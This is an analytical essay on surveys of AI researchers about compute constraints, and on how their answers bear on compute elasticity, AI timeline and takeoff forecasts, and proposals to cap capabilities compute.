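# Surveys of AI researchers about compute limits as evidence for AI timelines

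## What the surveys ask and how the answers enter a forecast

Since 2016, survey teams and forecasters have asked AI researchers how much computing power they use, whether a shortage has held them up, and how their work would go with ten times more or ten times less. The answers bear on two kinds of forecast. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The answers matter here because AI's past gains came alongside very fast growth in computing power, which may slow. A takeoff forecast covers the period in which AI that automates AI research goes on to far exceed human ability. Labor would be plentiful in that period, because a company can copy software cheaply, but new chips would still need factories and electricity. Researchers might know how far plentiful labor could advance their work without more chips, but they might not. Nearly all the survey answers are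 self-reports, meaning respondents' own statements that nobody has checked against records.

### Training runs and experiments

Compute means computing power used for AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI runs on). Because chips differ a good deal, people also measure it in equivalents of a single well-known chip.

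An AI company's research compute goes mainly into the final training run of a model (training compute) and the trial runs that test ideas beforehand (experiment compute). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, sketches a typical month at a leading company. One big training run uses most of the research compute. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at the smallest scale get a larger test, and the best go into the big run.

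More training compute makes a model more able even if nobody has a new idea. Experiment compute works through software progress, the improvement in algorithms and data that gets more ability from the same compute. Researchers who complain about compute usually mean compute for experiments. The two kinds of compute can have very different effects on a forecast. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, while research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought that a slight underestimate.

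### The questions

The simplest question is how much compute a respondent uses. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 US researchers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The survey asked for the GPU-hours and the cost of each person's most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. Even this question is hard to answer. Only 332 people gave GPU-hours and 261 gave a cost, and someone whose university already owns the machines may report a cost of zero.

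A second kind of question is whether a shortage has changed researchers' plans. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, and asked the same about data and people. The answers can miss researchers who adapted long ago, because they may have no rejected project to report. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

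Gelles and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the budget of their current or latest project had doubled, and to say whether they would first spend the extra money on compute, researchers, engineers, or data work.

None of these yields a ratio between compute and speed. Estimating one requires asking how much faster or slower the work would go with a given multiple or fraction of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on informal polls that asked how much faster "overall research progress" would be with ten times as much compute, and how much slower with 10% as much. Gelles and colleagues recount that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had earlier asked experts about progress with unlimited compute.

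The fifth kind of question is about the past and covers the whole field. A 2022 survey by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace asked how today's AI capabilities would differ if past supplies of hardware, data, funding, researchers or algorithms had been different. To answer the hardware version carefully, a respondent has to consider both smaller training runs and fewer experiments, so the answer mixes the two uses of compute. The question about a respondent's own research mostly leaves out training runs.

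### Compute elasticity

Forecasters usually turn a "ten times less" answer into an exponent *a*, called the compute elasticity. They treat research speed as proportional to compute raised to the power *a*, with everything else fixed. If *a* is 0, compute makes no difference, and if *a* is 1, halving compute halves research speed.

If a researcher expects to keep 50% of their speed after a tenfold cut in compute, then 10^−*a* = 0.5, so *a* = log10(2) = 0.30. By the same formula, a hundredfold cut would leave 25% of the original speed, and a tenfold increase would double the original speed. A respondent who answers "half as fast" for the cut and "hardly any faster" for the increase has given two different elasticities, and the forecaster must choose between them or stop assuming a constant exponent.

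Kwa (2026), writing at the AI evaluation group METR, uses exponents of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labor, taken from an argument by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With these exponents, tripling compute multiplies research input by about 1.6, and cutting compute to a tenth would reduce research to 35% of its original speed.

"I am limited by compute" means that compute is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would speed the work up most right now, but it gives no such number. A lab with Kwa's exponents might spend three quarters of its budget on compute and a quarter on staff. Spending another 1% of the budget on compute would buy 1.3% more compute and raise speed by 0.6%, while spending it on staff would buy 4% more labor and raise speed by 2.2%. Everyone at that lab could truthfully say that labor is the binding constraint, yet a tenfold cut in compute would still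 reduce their speed by 65%. If the lab instead spent a quarter of its budget on compute and the rest on staff, compute would be the binding constraint, but the exponents and the loss from a tenfold cut would be the same.

About half of the CSET respondents said they would spend a doubled budget on people first, and about a fifth said compute. Heavy users of compute chose compute more often. These answers describe the respondents' own situations, which is useful to a government deciding what to subsidize but does little to help a forecaster estimate *a*.

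### The arrival date

One use of the answers is to work out how much a slowdown in compute growth would postpone a given level of ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out the chain in a few equations. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. The horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is a multiplier for how good the algorithms are. The algorithms improve according to

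d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is experiment compute, λ is the strength of its effect, and β captures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a short adjustment *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate *g*, the horizon grows at a rate proportional to (1 + λ/β) × *g*. Halve the growth of compute and you halve the growth of the horizon.

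Whitfill and colleagues then put OpenAI's spending projections into their forecast. Under those projections, compute growth starts to slow around 2028, and AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

That equation for *A* has no labor term. Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because doing so keeps the mathematics simple. They didn't take this assumption from a survey, but a survey could support or undermine it. Their appendix sketches an alternative in which experiment compute and labor both contribute to *A*. An example with arbitrary numbers shows the direction of the effect, which would be the same with others. If λ/β is 1, the two inputs have equal exponents, and labor keeps growing as fast as compute used to, then halving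 compute growth reduces horizon growth to 62.5% of its old rate, compared with 50% when labor is left out. The forecast delay is therefore smaller if researchers would lose less from a compute cut.

Researchers' answers about their own experiments don't measure the direct effect of larger training runs, which has to be measured on the models themselves. The answers can still matter a lot, because in most simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), software contributes the larger share of progress toward human-level AI.

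### Research speed once AI does the labor

A takeoff forecast needs a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. To estimate it, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that every researcher at a company works 30 times faster while the chips stay the same, so the researchers have a thirtieth as much compute for each day they experience. The multiplier is therefore 30 times the fraction of research speed that remains after a thirtyfold cut in compute. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is a constant *a*, the multiplier is 30^(1−*a*).

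| Speed left with a tenth of the compute | Compute elasticity *a* | Speed left with a hundredth | Multiplier if researchers work 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | 64% | 22 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 36% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 25% | 11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 16% | 8 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 4% | 3 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland, informed by the polls, guessed 40% for the tenfold cut and extended it to 22% for a thirtyfold cut, which gives a multiplier of about 7. (A strictly constant exponent would give 26% and nearly 8.) The table shows that even fairly close answers can produce very different multipliers, with 60% giving 14 and 40% giving 8.

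A constant exponent has an awkward consequence, though. Unless *a* is 1, enough labor can push research to any speed at all, on the same chips. Many people find that hard to believe, since AI research is experimental and experiments have to run on something. Economists have a more general formula that allows for a limit, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

speed = [*w* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

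*K* is compute and *L* is labor, both set to 1 today, and *w* is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The more usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Kwa's examples are butter and margarine, which replace each other easily, and left and right shoes, which don't. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the constant-exponent case, with *a* equal to *w*.

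When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, more labor can raise speed only up to a ceiling. With equal weights, ρ = −0.2 and compute held at 1, the labor term is 0.5 divided by the fifth root of *L*, so it shrinks as labor grows. With 32 times the labor, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the bracket comes to 0.75, and speed is 0.75^−5, or about 4 times today's. With 100,000 times the labor, speed is about 20 times today's. With unlimited labor, the labor term falls to zero and only the compute term, 0.5, is left in the bracket, so the ceiling is 0.5^−5 = 32 times today's speed.

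Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through other values of ρ. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, 4 for −0.5, about 6 for −0.4 and 1,024 for −0.1. Forethought treats the weight as less important, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 411 with a weight of 0.3 on compute and about 6 with a weight of 0.7.

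The debate over which ρ to use has relied mostly on estimates from other fields. The research group Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which implies a ceiling of 6. Forethought objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. And better algorithms let a lab run more experiments of a given ability on the same chips, so fixed compute doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This seems to me the best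 point in the exchange.

Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within that range makes little difference early in a takeoff. The second claim understates the difference. With a thousand times today's labor and equal weights, the formula gives a speed of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0.

The "ten times less" compute question can't settle whether there is a ceiling on how much extra labor can speed up research. At equal weights, a respondent should report keeping 28% of their speed if ρ = −0.2 and 32% if ρ = 0. Nobody knows their own research precisely enough to tell these apart, yet ρ = −0.2 implies a ceiling of 32 times the current speed, while ρ = 0 implies no ceiling. To learn about the ceiling directly, an interviewer has to ask about far more labor on the same chips, which no respondent has experienced.

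### The delay from a cut in compute

The remaining use is in policy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute and cap the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (their term for the fast self-improvement central to a takeoff) by a year.

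The compute elasticity, *a*, helps explain why a large cut in compute can cause only a modest delay. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. Reducing that share to 15% cuts it by more than three quarters. If *a* is 0.30, software progress continues at 65% of its former speed, and a year's progress takes about eighteen and a half months. If *a* is 0.45, it takes 23 months. This calculation covers only the slower research. The cap also applies to training runs, so the models would lose some ability directly, whatever the researchers say about their experiments.

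## Conference surveys on unlimited compute and slower hardware progress, 2016 to 2023

The earliest of these surveys recruited people who attended AI conferences or had written papers for them. Almost all the questions were about the progress of the whole field rather than the respondents' own projects. In one survey, researchers also forecast the growth of training compute, and enough time has passed to check the forecast's accuracy.

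### The 2018 survey

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three conferences held in the summer of 2018. ICML (machine learning) and IJCAI (AI in general) met back to back in Stockholm. HLAI, a meeting in Prague on human-level AI, included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence. They approached attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses from those willing to take part, 286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague. 203 people responded, and 164 of them finished the survey.

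The HLAI attendees made up 45 of the 164 respondents and expected AI to reach every level of ability in the survey sooner than the others did, but the compute results don't separate the two groups. Another seven respondents had jobs in areas such as human resources, sales or journalism, and the team dropped them from its statistical analysis as non-experts. The compute results seem to include these seven, because the main figure, 51.2%, matches 84 people out of 164 but no whole number out of 157.

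Most of the survey was about when AI could do a given share of the tasks people are paid for. The two compute questions came at the end, on a page with a chart.

### The forecast of compute growth

The chart came from a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez. It plotted the training compute of landmark AI models over about six years, on a logarithmic scale, and showed it doubling every 3.5 months (3.4 months according to Gelles and colleagues). Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for the probability that the trend would continue for five years and for ten. In the combined forecast, the probability that it would continue for ten years was more than 75%.

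A doubling every 3.5 months is nearly elevenfold growth per year. That comes to a factor of about 145,000 over five years and 21 billion over ten.

The trend ended almost immediately. The largest model on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, took about twice as much training compute, whereas the trend implied more than 400 times as much. Growth then picked up again, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models grew by an average of only four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, doubling every five to six months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 1,000 to 3,000 in five years, so the five-year forecast was too high by a factor of roughly 50 to 140.

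The ten-year forecast runs until 2028, but it has already failed too. A training run would need about 3 × 10^32 operations to be on the trend line in October 2026. Ten billion Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of recent years, would take a year at full rated speed to do that many. Newer chips are faster, but nobody has anything close to the equivalent. If the four-to-fivefold pace held after 2024, training compute grew by a factor of 65,000 to 390,000 in the eight years after the survey, compared with 180 million on the trend line.

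On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score, a 75% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.56, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25. This is a single forecast, and people who say 75% should be wrong a quarter of the time. Still, the respondents could have seen the problem in 2018. If a large training run cost a million dollars then and computing became 20 times cheaper over the following decade, ten more years on the trend would raise the price of one run to about a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual output.

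Perhaps many respondents never did the multiplication and just judged whether a straight line on a chart looked likely to continue. Or they may have read the question more loosely, as asking whether training compute would keep growing exponentially at some high rate. On that reading, their forecasts have been accurate so far. Either explanation is a problem for forecasters who want to use these answers as numbers, because what respondents had in mind could differ from the literal question by several orders of magnitude.

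There is other evidence that these respondents were careless with probabilities. The survey included four test questions about events expected within about three years, such as the arrival of self-driving cars. Of the 157 experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one.

### The answers on unlimited compute

The last question was how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited compute. Respondents chose from a fixed scale, and 51.2% expected an increase of 100% or more, or progress at least twice as fast. With 164 respondents, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so it isn't clear that a majority of the people at these conferences held that view. Gelles and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a majority expecting an increase of 50% or more. They also point out that the survey had no comparable question about data or talent. The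 same respondents might have expected unlimited talent to speed up progress just as much, or more.

The published percentage combines everyone who expected progress to become at least twice as fast. It doesn't distinguish respondents who expected a twofold speedup from those who expected a hundredfold one, a difference that matters greatly for forecasting takeoff.

If the compute elasticity *a* is constant and above zero, unlimited compute gives unlimited speed. Someone who expects speed only to double must therefore believe that another input, such as researchers' time, would soon limit progress. With ρ below zero, the CES formula then gives a ceiling of (1 − *w*)^(1/ρ), where *w* is the weight on compute. The ceiling for unlimited labor has the same form, with *w* in place of 1 − *w*.

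If labor and compute have equal weights, unlimited labor and unlimited compute have the same maximum effect on the speed of research. A respondent who answers "twice as fast" has in effect chosen ρ = −1, and should also expect unlimited labor on today's chips to at most double the speed of research. That is far more pessimistic about takeoff than Forethought's range for ρ, which was −0.2 to 0. A respondent who believes ρ = −0.2 should answer that unlimited compute would make progress 32 times as fast, and the 51.2% includes both answers.

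Compute's weight also matters a great deal. If it is 0.3, "twice as fast" implies ρ of about −0.5, and unlimited labor could speed up research about tenfold. If it is 0.7, the limit is about 1.2 times today's speed. A forecaster would need a second question, about unlimited or very plentiful labor, to tell these cases apart.

I doubt the answers could support such a strong conclusion even with the second question. "AI progress" includes the models themselves, and unlimited compute would allow training runs of any size. A respondent might picture a single huge jump in ability, followed by progress much as before, and it's hard to say what percentage that person should choose.

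### The AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, instead asked in its surveys how much of the past decade's progress would have been lost if the field had had less of a given input.

The questions go back to a 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The survey received 352 responses from authors at two large machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, a response rate of 21%. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia. The questionnaire also asked how inputs such as hardware affect the rate of AI research, but the paper does not report the answers to those questions.

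Answers are available from the next round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the survey by Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace mentioned earlier. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the 2021 conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. Each respondent got a random subset of the questions, and the summary of results doesn't give the number who answered the ones about inputs. Three blocks in the questionnaire are labelled "4 of 7", which suggests that each respondent saw one of the three, so the number is probably a few hundred at most.

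For each input, respondents imagined a change and then answered the question "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" The questionnaire included examples of possible answers.

| Input | Imagined change | Example answers shown | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computing costs fell by a factor of 5, not 20 | 75% and 20% | 60% less progress |
| Training data | Half the effort to make datasets larger and more available | 20% | 50% less |
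| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms | 20% | 50% less |
| Funding | Half the budget, such as $10 million a year where a lab had $20 million | 20% | 35% less |
| Researchers | Half the researcher effort, such as 500 people where there had been 1,000 | 50% and 20% | 25% less |

Hardware ranks first and researchers last. Taken at face value, this ranking supports the view that compute matters more than people, and therefore that slower hardware progress would delay timelines considerably.

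But the hypothetical changes differ in size. The researcher question halves the number of researchers throughout the decade. In the hardware question, costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20, so by the end of the period a given budget buys only a quarter as much compute. (The length of the period is unclear, because the question's wording is "the last n years", with no value given for n.) If respondents had imagined a quarter as many researchers, the median loss would surely have been larger than 25%.

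The examples in the questions may also have influenced the answers. AI Impacts told respondents to write 75 for hardware if they thought progress was proportional to the compute a dollar buys. The hardware question had the highest example and got the highest median. The examples can't fully explain the answers, since the questions about data and algorithms mentioned only 20% and still had medians of 50%. Each question had only one version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

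A respondent who thought that progress follows the logarithm of compute per dollar should have answered about 46%, because a factor of 5 is 54% of the way to a factor of 20 on a log scale. The median answer was 60%, which is between this and the 75% implied by the proportional view. Many respondents may simply have picked a number in between.

The funding answer fits badly with the others. Labs spend their money on both researchers and compute, so halving all budgets should hurt much more than halving the number of researchers, but the medians differ by only 10 points, at 35% for budgets and 25% for researchers. It seems more likely to me that people answered each question separately, by feel, than that they assumed salaries would have fallen and the same people would have worked for less.

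### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in the fall of 2023 with authors from six venues. The survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents (15% of those contacted), though each person again saw only some of the questions. Slower hardware progress still had the largest estimated effect. Researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest, although algorithms had tied for second a year earlier. Respondents from the two original conferences answered other questions very similarly to the full sample, so the new venues probably don't explain the change.

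Grace and colleagues found that the averages for the five inputs were fairly close together, and say this "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. I don't think the data can support that. As described above, the imagined changes were unequal. The answers also included far more zeros and hundreds than the team had expected, so they suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 means that with half as much of one input, the field would have made no progress in a decade. If a similar share of people misread each of the five questions, their answers would push the five averages closer together, whatever the other respondents believed.

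Gelles and colleagues also found, with a differently worded question, that researchers credited compute more than any other input for the past decade's progress, so hardware's first place in the ranking looks fairly solid. The percentages are much weaker evidence because wording can change answers substantially. In the 2023 survey's timeline questions, respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

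Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 surveys together as a journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The main text no longer had a section on the causes of AI progress.

### What a forecaster can take from the hardware answer

Timeline forecasters need to know how much longer a given level of AI will take if computing gets cheaper more slowly, and the hardware question is close to that one. With the median answer of 60% less progress, ten years of progress would have taken 25.

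The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a very different result for the same change, because in it ability depends on the growth of compute on a log scale. At 4.5 times a year, training compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 million in ten years, mainly because companies spend more and partly because chips get cheaper. Ending the decade with a quarter as much compute removes about 9% of that growth on a log scale, and therefore about 9% of the progress. The same shortfall in experiment compute would have a similar effect.

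Rounding can't explain the gap between 9% and 60%. Some of the gap could be real, because companies might not have raised their spending so much if chips had stayed expensive. Some respondents may have been thinking of small university groups with fixed budgets, which could get more compute only if chips became cheaper. I suspect most respondents answered a simpler question, about how AI would have done with "half the hardware progress", and didn't separate the price of compute from the amount that labs bought.

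### Why these answers give no elasticity for a laboratory

The compute elasticity implied by the hardware answer roughly doubles depending on how the shortfall in compute is measured. If 40% of the progress remains with a quarter of the compute, then 4^−*a* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.66. But the shortfall reached a factor of four only at the end of the period, having grown from nothing, and its average on a log scale was a factor of two. With that figure, 2^−*a* = 0.4 and *a* = 1.3, which would mean that halving compute more than halves the speed of research. The first calculation makes sense if progress depends mainly on the size of the latest training runs, and the second if it builds up from experiments throughout the period. The question's wording doesn't determine which one to use.

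Even a precise answer would describe the whole field over a decade, not one company that suddenly loses its chips. A single laboratory that loses compute can still copy methods from other laboratories' papers, but when the whole field loses compute, there are fewer methods to copy. The loss to the field could therefore be much larger than the loss to one laboratory. On the other hand, over a decade of expensive chips, researchers would move toward ideas that need less compute, and students might pick other subjects. A company that loses most of its chips next month can't adjust like that, so it might suffer more than the decade-long answer suggests. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

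The unlimited-compute question has the same problem of not distinguishing the field from a single laboratory. We also can't calculate an exponent from it, because it doesn't specify a finite change in compute.

Both sets of questions are mostly of historical interest for forecasts made now. Forecasters who want an elasticity now ask about ten times more or ten times less compute, and interviewers have questioned people at AI companies, whom they can ask to clarify their answers. There is also little reason now to ask researchers at a conference about the growth of training compute, because Epoch AI estimates training compute model by model and forecasters can project its growth from companies' spending plans.

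## The Georgetown survey of 2022 and surveys of academics short of GPUs

The CSET survey asked researchers about their own projects, whereas the conference surveys asked them to imagine a different history for the whole field. It also let respondents name something other than compute as scarcer. CSET published the results in April 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles and colleagues presented them again at a conference in 2024. They concluded that a lack of talent or data holds most AI researchers back more than a lack of compute does. Yet in surveys that other teams ran in 2021 and 2024, most respondents said they couldn't run all the experiments they wanted.

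### Who received the CSET survey and who answered

Gelles and colleagues started with 27,172 email addresses of authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Academics dominate these venues, so the team also searched LinkedIn for machine learning engineers and for technical staff at 46 AI startups. They randomly selected about 5,000 of these profiles and found email addresses for 3,894. They sent the main survey in June 2022, after three pilots with 500 people each. The median respondent finished in eight minutes.

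The team received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of the people who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 in government.

Gelles and colleagues don't give the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate an exact response rate. If all 31,066 addresses received one, the rate was 1.7% counting all 533 responses, or 1.3% counting only the complete ones. In a CSET webinar in May 2023, Micah Musser, the lead author of the original report, blamed the low rate partly on addresses that nobody reads any more. That's plausible, since the oldest papers on the list were six years old. An earlier CSET survey of AI professionals had a rate of 1.4%. Other teams have had higher rates. AI Impacts reached 15% in 2023, and its *FAQ* on its methods gives 4% for another large survey of researchers.

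Musser also argued that the raw number of responses matters much more than the response rate. This is true of random error, which is at most about five percentage points for 410 people, but not of bias. If 20% of all researchers would spend extra money on compute first, and they were twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about compute, they would make up a third of the respondents, whether 500 people answered or 50,000. This survey may have had no such bias, or it may have had the opposite one, if people tired of hearing about compute were more likely to respond.

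Musser also offered the reassurance that the academic respondents were split about evenly between universities in the world's top 50, those ranked 51 to 200, and those ranked lower. For the same check, the paper instead reports 423 university email domains among all the people who were invited or who answered. At most 397 academics can have answered, even if every partial response came from an academic, so the count must include universities from which nobody replied. It shows that the team sent invitations widely, but not that the answers came from a wide range of universities.

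CSET also collected 47 responses by sharing the survey through networks. Adding them didn't change the main results, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of people who ignored the email. Ethics rules prevent CSET from releasing the raw data, so outsiders can't reweight the answers.

### Talent, data and compute in the respondents' own projects

Respondents described two projects from the previous five years, the one that had contributed most to its field and the one that had used the most compute. For 67% of respondents, these were the same project. Ninety percent said "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to the success of the project that had contributed most, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

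I don't think this comparison shows much. All research takes skill, so few people will say their best work didn't. The word "large" makes it harder to say the same of compute, because a project that would have been impossible without eight GPUs for a month might still not count as using a large amount. Given that wording, 52% is quite a lot.

The question about a doubled budget is better because respondents had to choose what to spend the money on first. About a fifth would buy compute, and 52% would hire, counting both those who wanted researchers and those who wanted programmers or engineers.

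This answer does put a limit on the compute elasticity *a*, if we know how the project divides its money. The earlier example of a lab with Kwa's exponents follows a general rule. If the exponents are *a* for compute and 1 − *a* for labor, and a share *s* of the budget goes to compute, an extra dollar adds *a*/*s* units of speed when spent on compute and (1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*) when spent on labor, so labor is the better purchase exactly when *a* is smaller than *s*.

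An answer of "hire first" therefore implies only that *a* is below 0.75 for a company that spends three quarters of its budget on compute, but that *a* is below 0.1 for a university group that spends a tenth. The university group would keep at least 79% of its speed after a tenfold cut in compute. A forecaster who applies the university answer to companies without adjusting for the difference in budget shares will greatly underestimate how much compute matters.

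Gelles and colleagues don't report how respondents divided their budgets. Many academics may not have had to budget for compute, since 46% of them ran everything on machines at their own institution. It makes sense for academics to spend a grant on a student if their university has already paid for the GPUs.

Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Lack of data caused more revisions than lack of compute or lack of researchers, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

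Forecasters should care more about revised projects than abandoned ones, because counting only the abandoned ones misses most of the effect of scarce compute. A researcher who is short of GPUs will usually go ahead with a smaller model or test fewer variants. An elasticity between 0 and 1 would produce this pattern, in which less compute makes the work slower or less thorough without stopping it.

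The ranking of inputs also depends on which options respondents are given. When Gelles and colleagues listed five things the government might provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. The team's explanation is that researchers want flexible resources and may have pictured technical staff as outsiders they hadn't vetted. That seems right, and it means "talent" came first in the earlier questions partly because respondents could imagine hiring exactly the people they wanted.

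### Why heavy users worry most

Gelles and colleagues found that concern about having enough compute over the next decade rose with the number of GPU-hours a respondent had used. Academics at the upper end of the range were the most worried group. Heavy users had also changed their plans more often for lack of compute. Lack of access alone doesn't explain this pattern, because if it did, the people with the fewest GPUs should worry the most.

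Gelles and colleagues suggest self-selection as an explanation. Researchers choose their problems, and those who choose ones that benefit from more compute use a lot of it and keep wanting more. Researchers whose work runs on one GPU have little use for ten. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Gelles and Kinoshita said that academics without much compute "have already figured out how to work without it".

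Access to compute could still have driven researchers' original choice of research, as Musser acknowledged in the webinar. The survey can't distinguish researchers who never wanted to train large models from those who gave up on the idea in graduate school.

Ten times more compute would do little for a project that a researcher designed to run on one GPU, but it might do a lot for that researcher's next project. A survey about current work therefore measures the short-run elasticity, which is small. The long-run elasticity, after researchers have changed subjects, could be several times larger. Gelles and Kinoshita made a similar point to AIhub when they said that their findings don't rule out that more compute would let researchers solve problems they can't solve now.

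### Which researchers matter for a timeline

Tim Hwang, who moderated the CSET webinar, raised the objection with Musser that most AI researchers may get by without much compute, but language models, the biggest advance of recent years, need enormous amounts of it.

Musser replied that he doubted China's government valued language models as highly as people in Washington assumed. He also pointed out that governments normally fund many lines of research instead of betting on one. The second point is a good reply if the question is what a science agency should pay for. Neither is much use to a forecaster, who wants to know when AI will reach some level of ability and has no reason to count every researcher equally.

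An example with invented numbers shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose that 5% of researchers work on the most capable models and all of them would buy compute first, while only 15% of the others would. A survey that counts everyone equally would show 19% in favor of compute, close to CSET's result. If the 5% produce 80% of the progress relevant to a timeline, weighting responses by progress raises that share to 83%.

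Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and Gelles and colleagues concede in their conclusion that progress toward more general models "is presently constrained by compute". They argue that this affects only a small minority of researchers. Both claims can be true, but the constraint on progress is what matters for timelines.

In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023), an opinion piece for The Hill, Musser also noted that most of the charts of rapidly growing training compute that had impressed policymakers draw on one database of "notable" models. About 75% of the latest 25 entries with known compute were language models, which he called "important but anomalous". CSET's *AI and Compute*, an earlier report that he co-wrote, also pointed out that most AI projects are far smaller than the ones on the charts. This was surely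 an accurate description of AI researchers' everyday work in 2022, but the timelines try to predict the future of the anomalous models.

The sample is also poorly suited to providing evidence about AI timelines, because two thirds of CSET's respondents were academics. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none that originated in academia. The survey also closed in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so even the academics' priorities may have changed.

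Academics still contribute to software progress. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, came largely from researchers at Stanford University in 2022. A method like this can start with a small group and then improve the world's largest models. Academics' survey answers therefore deserve some weight, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The heaviest users in the survey also used little compute compared with the leading AI companies. CSET's top bracket began at 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the bracket below when they compared levels of concern. Estimates by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had the equivalent of between three and four million H100s at the end of 2025, a little over a million each on average. A million H100s provide 500,000 GPU-hours in 30 minutes.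 If nine tenths of them were serving customers, the rest would take five hours.

Applying the CSET survey to these companies requires extrapolating the link between compute use and concern about compute far beyond the data. The link does suggest that compute matters more to these companies than to the average respondent. But Gelles and colleagues say they had too few heavy users and language modelers to draw strong conclusions about either group. Interviews at the leading companies are better evidence.

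### The expectation for the next decade

Respondents also said how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, and would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agreed for the past decade | Strongly agreed for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
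| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the shifts for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. (Musser told the webinar that compute came last for the next decade, but in the published figures the number of researchers did.)

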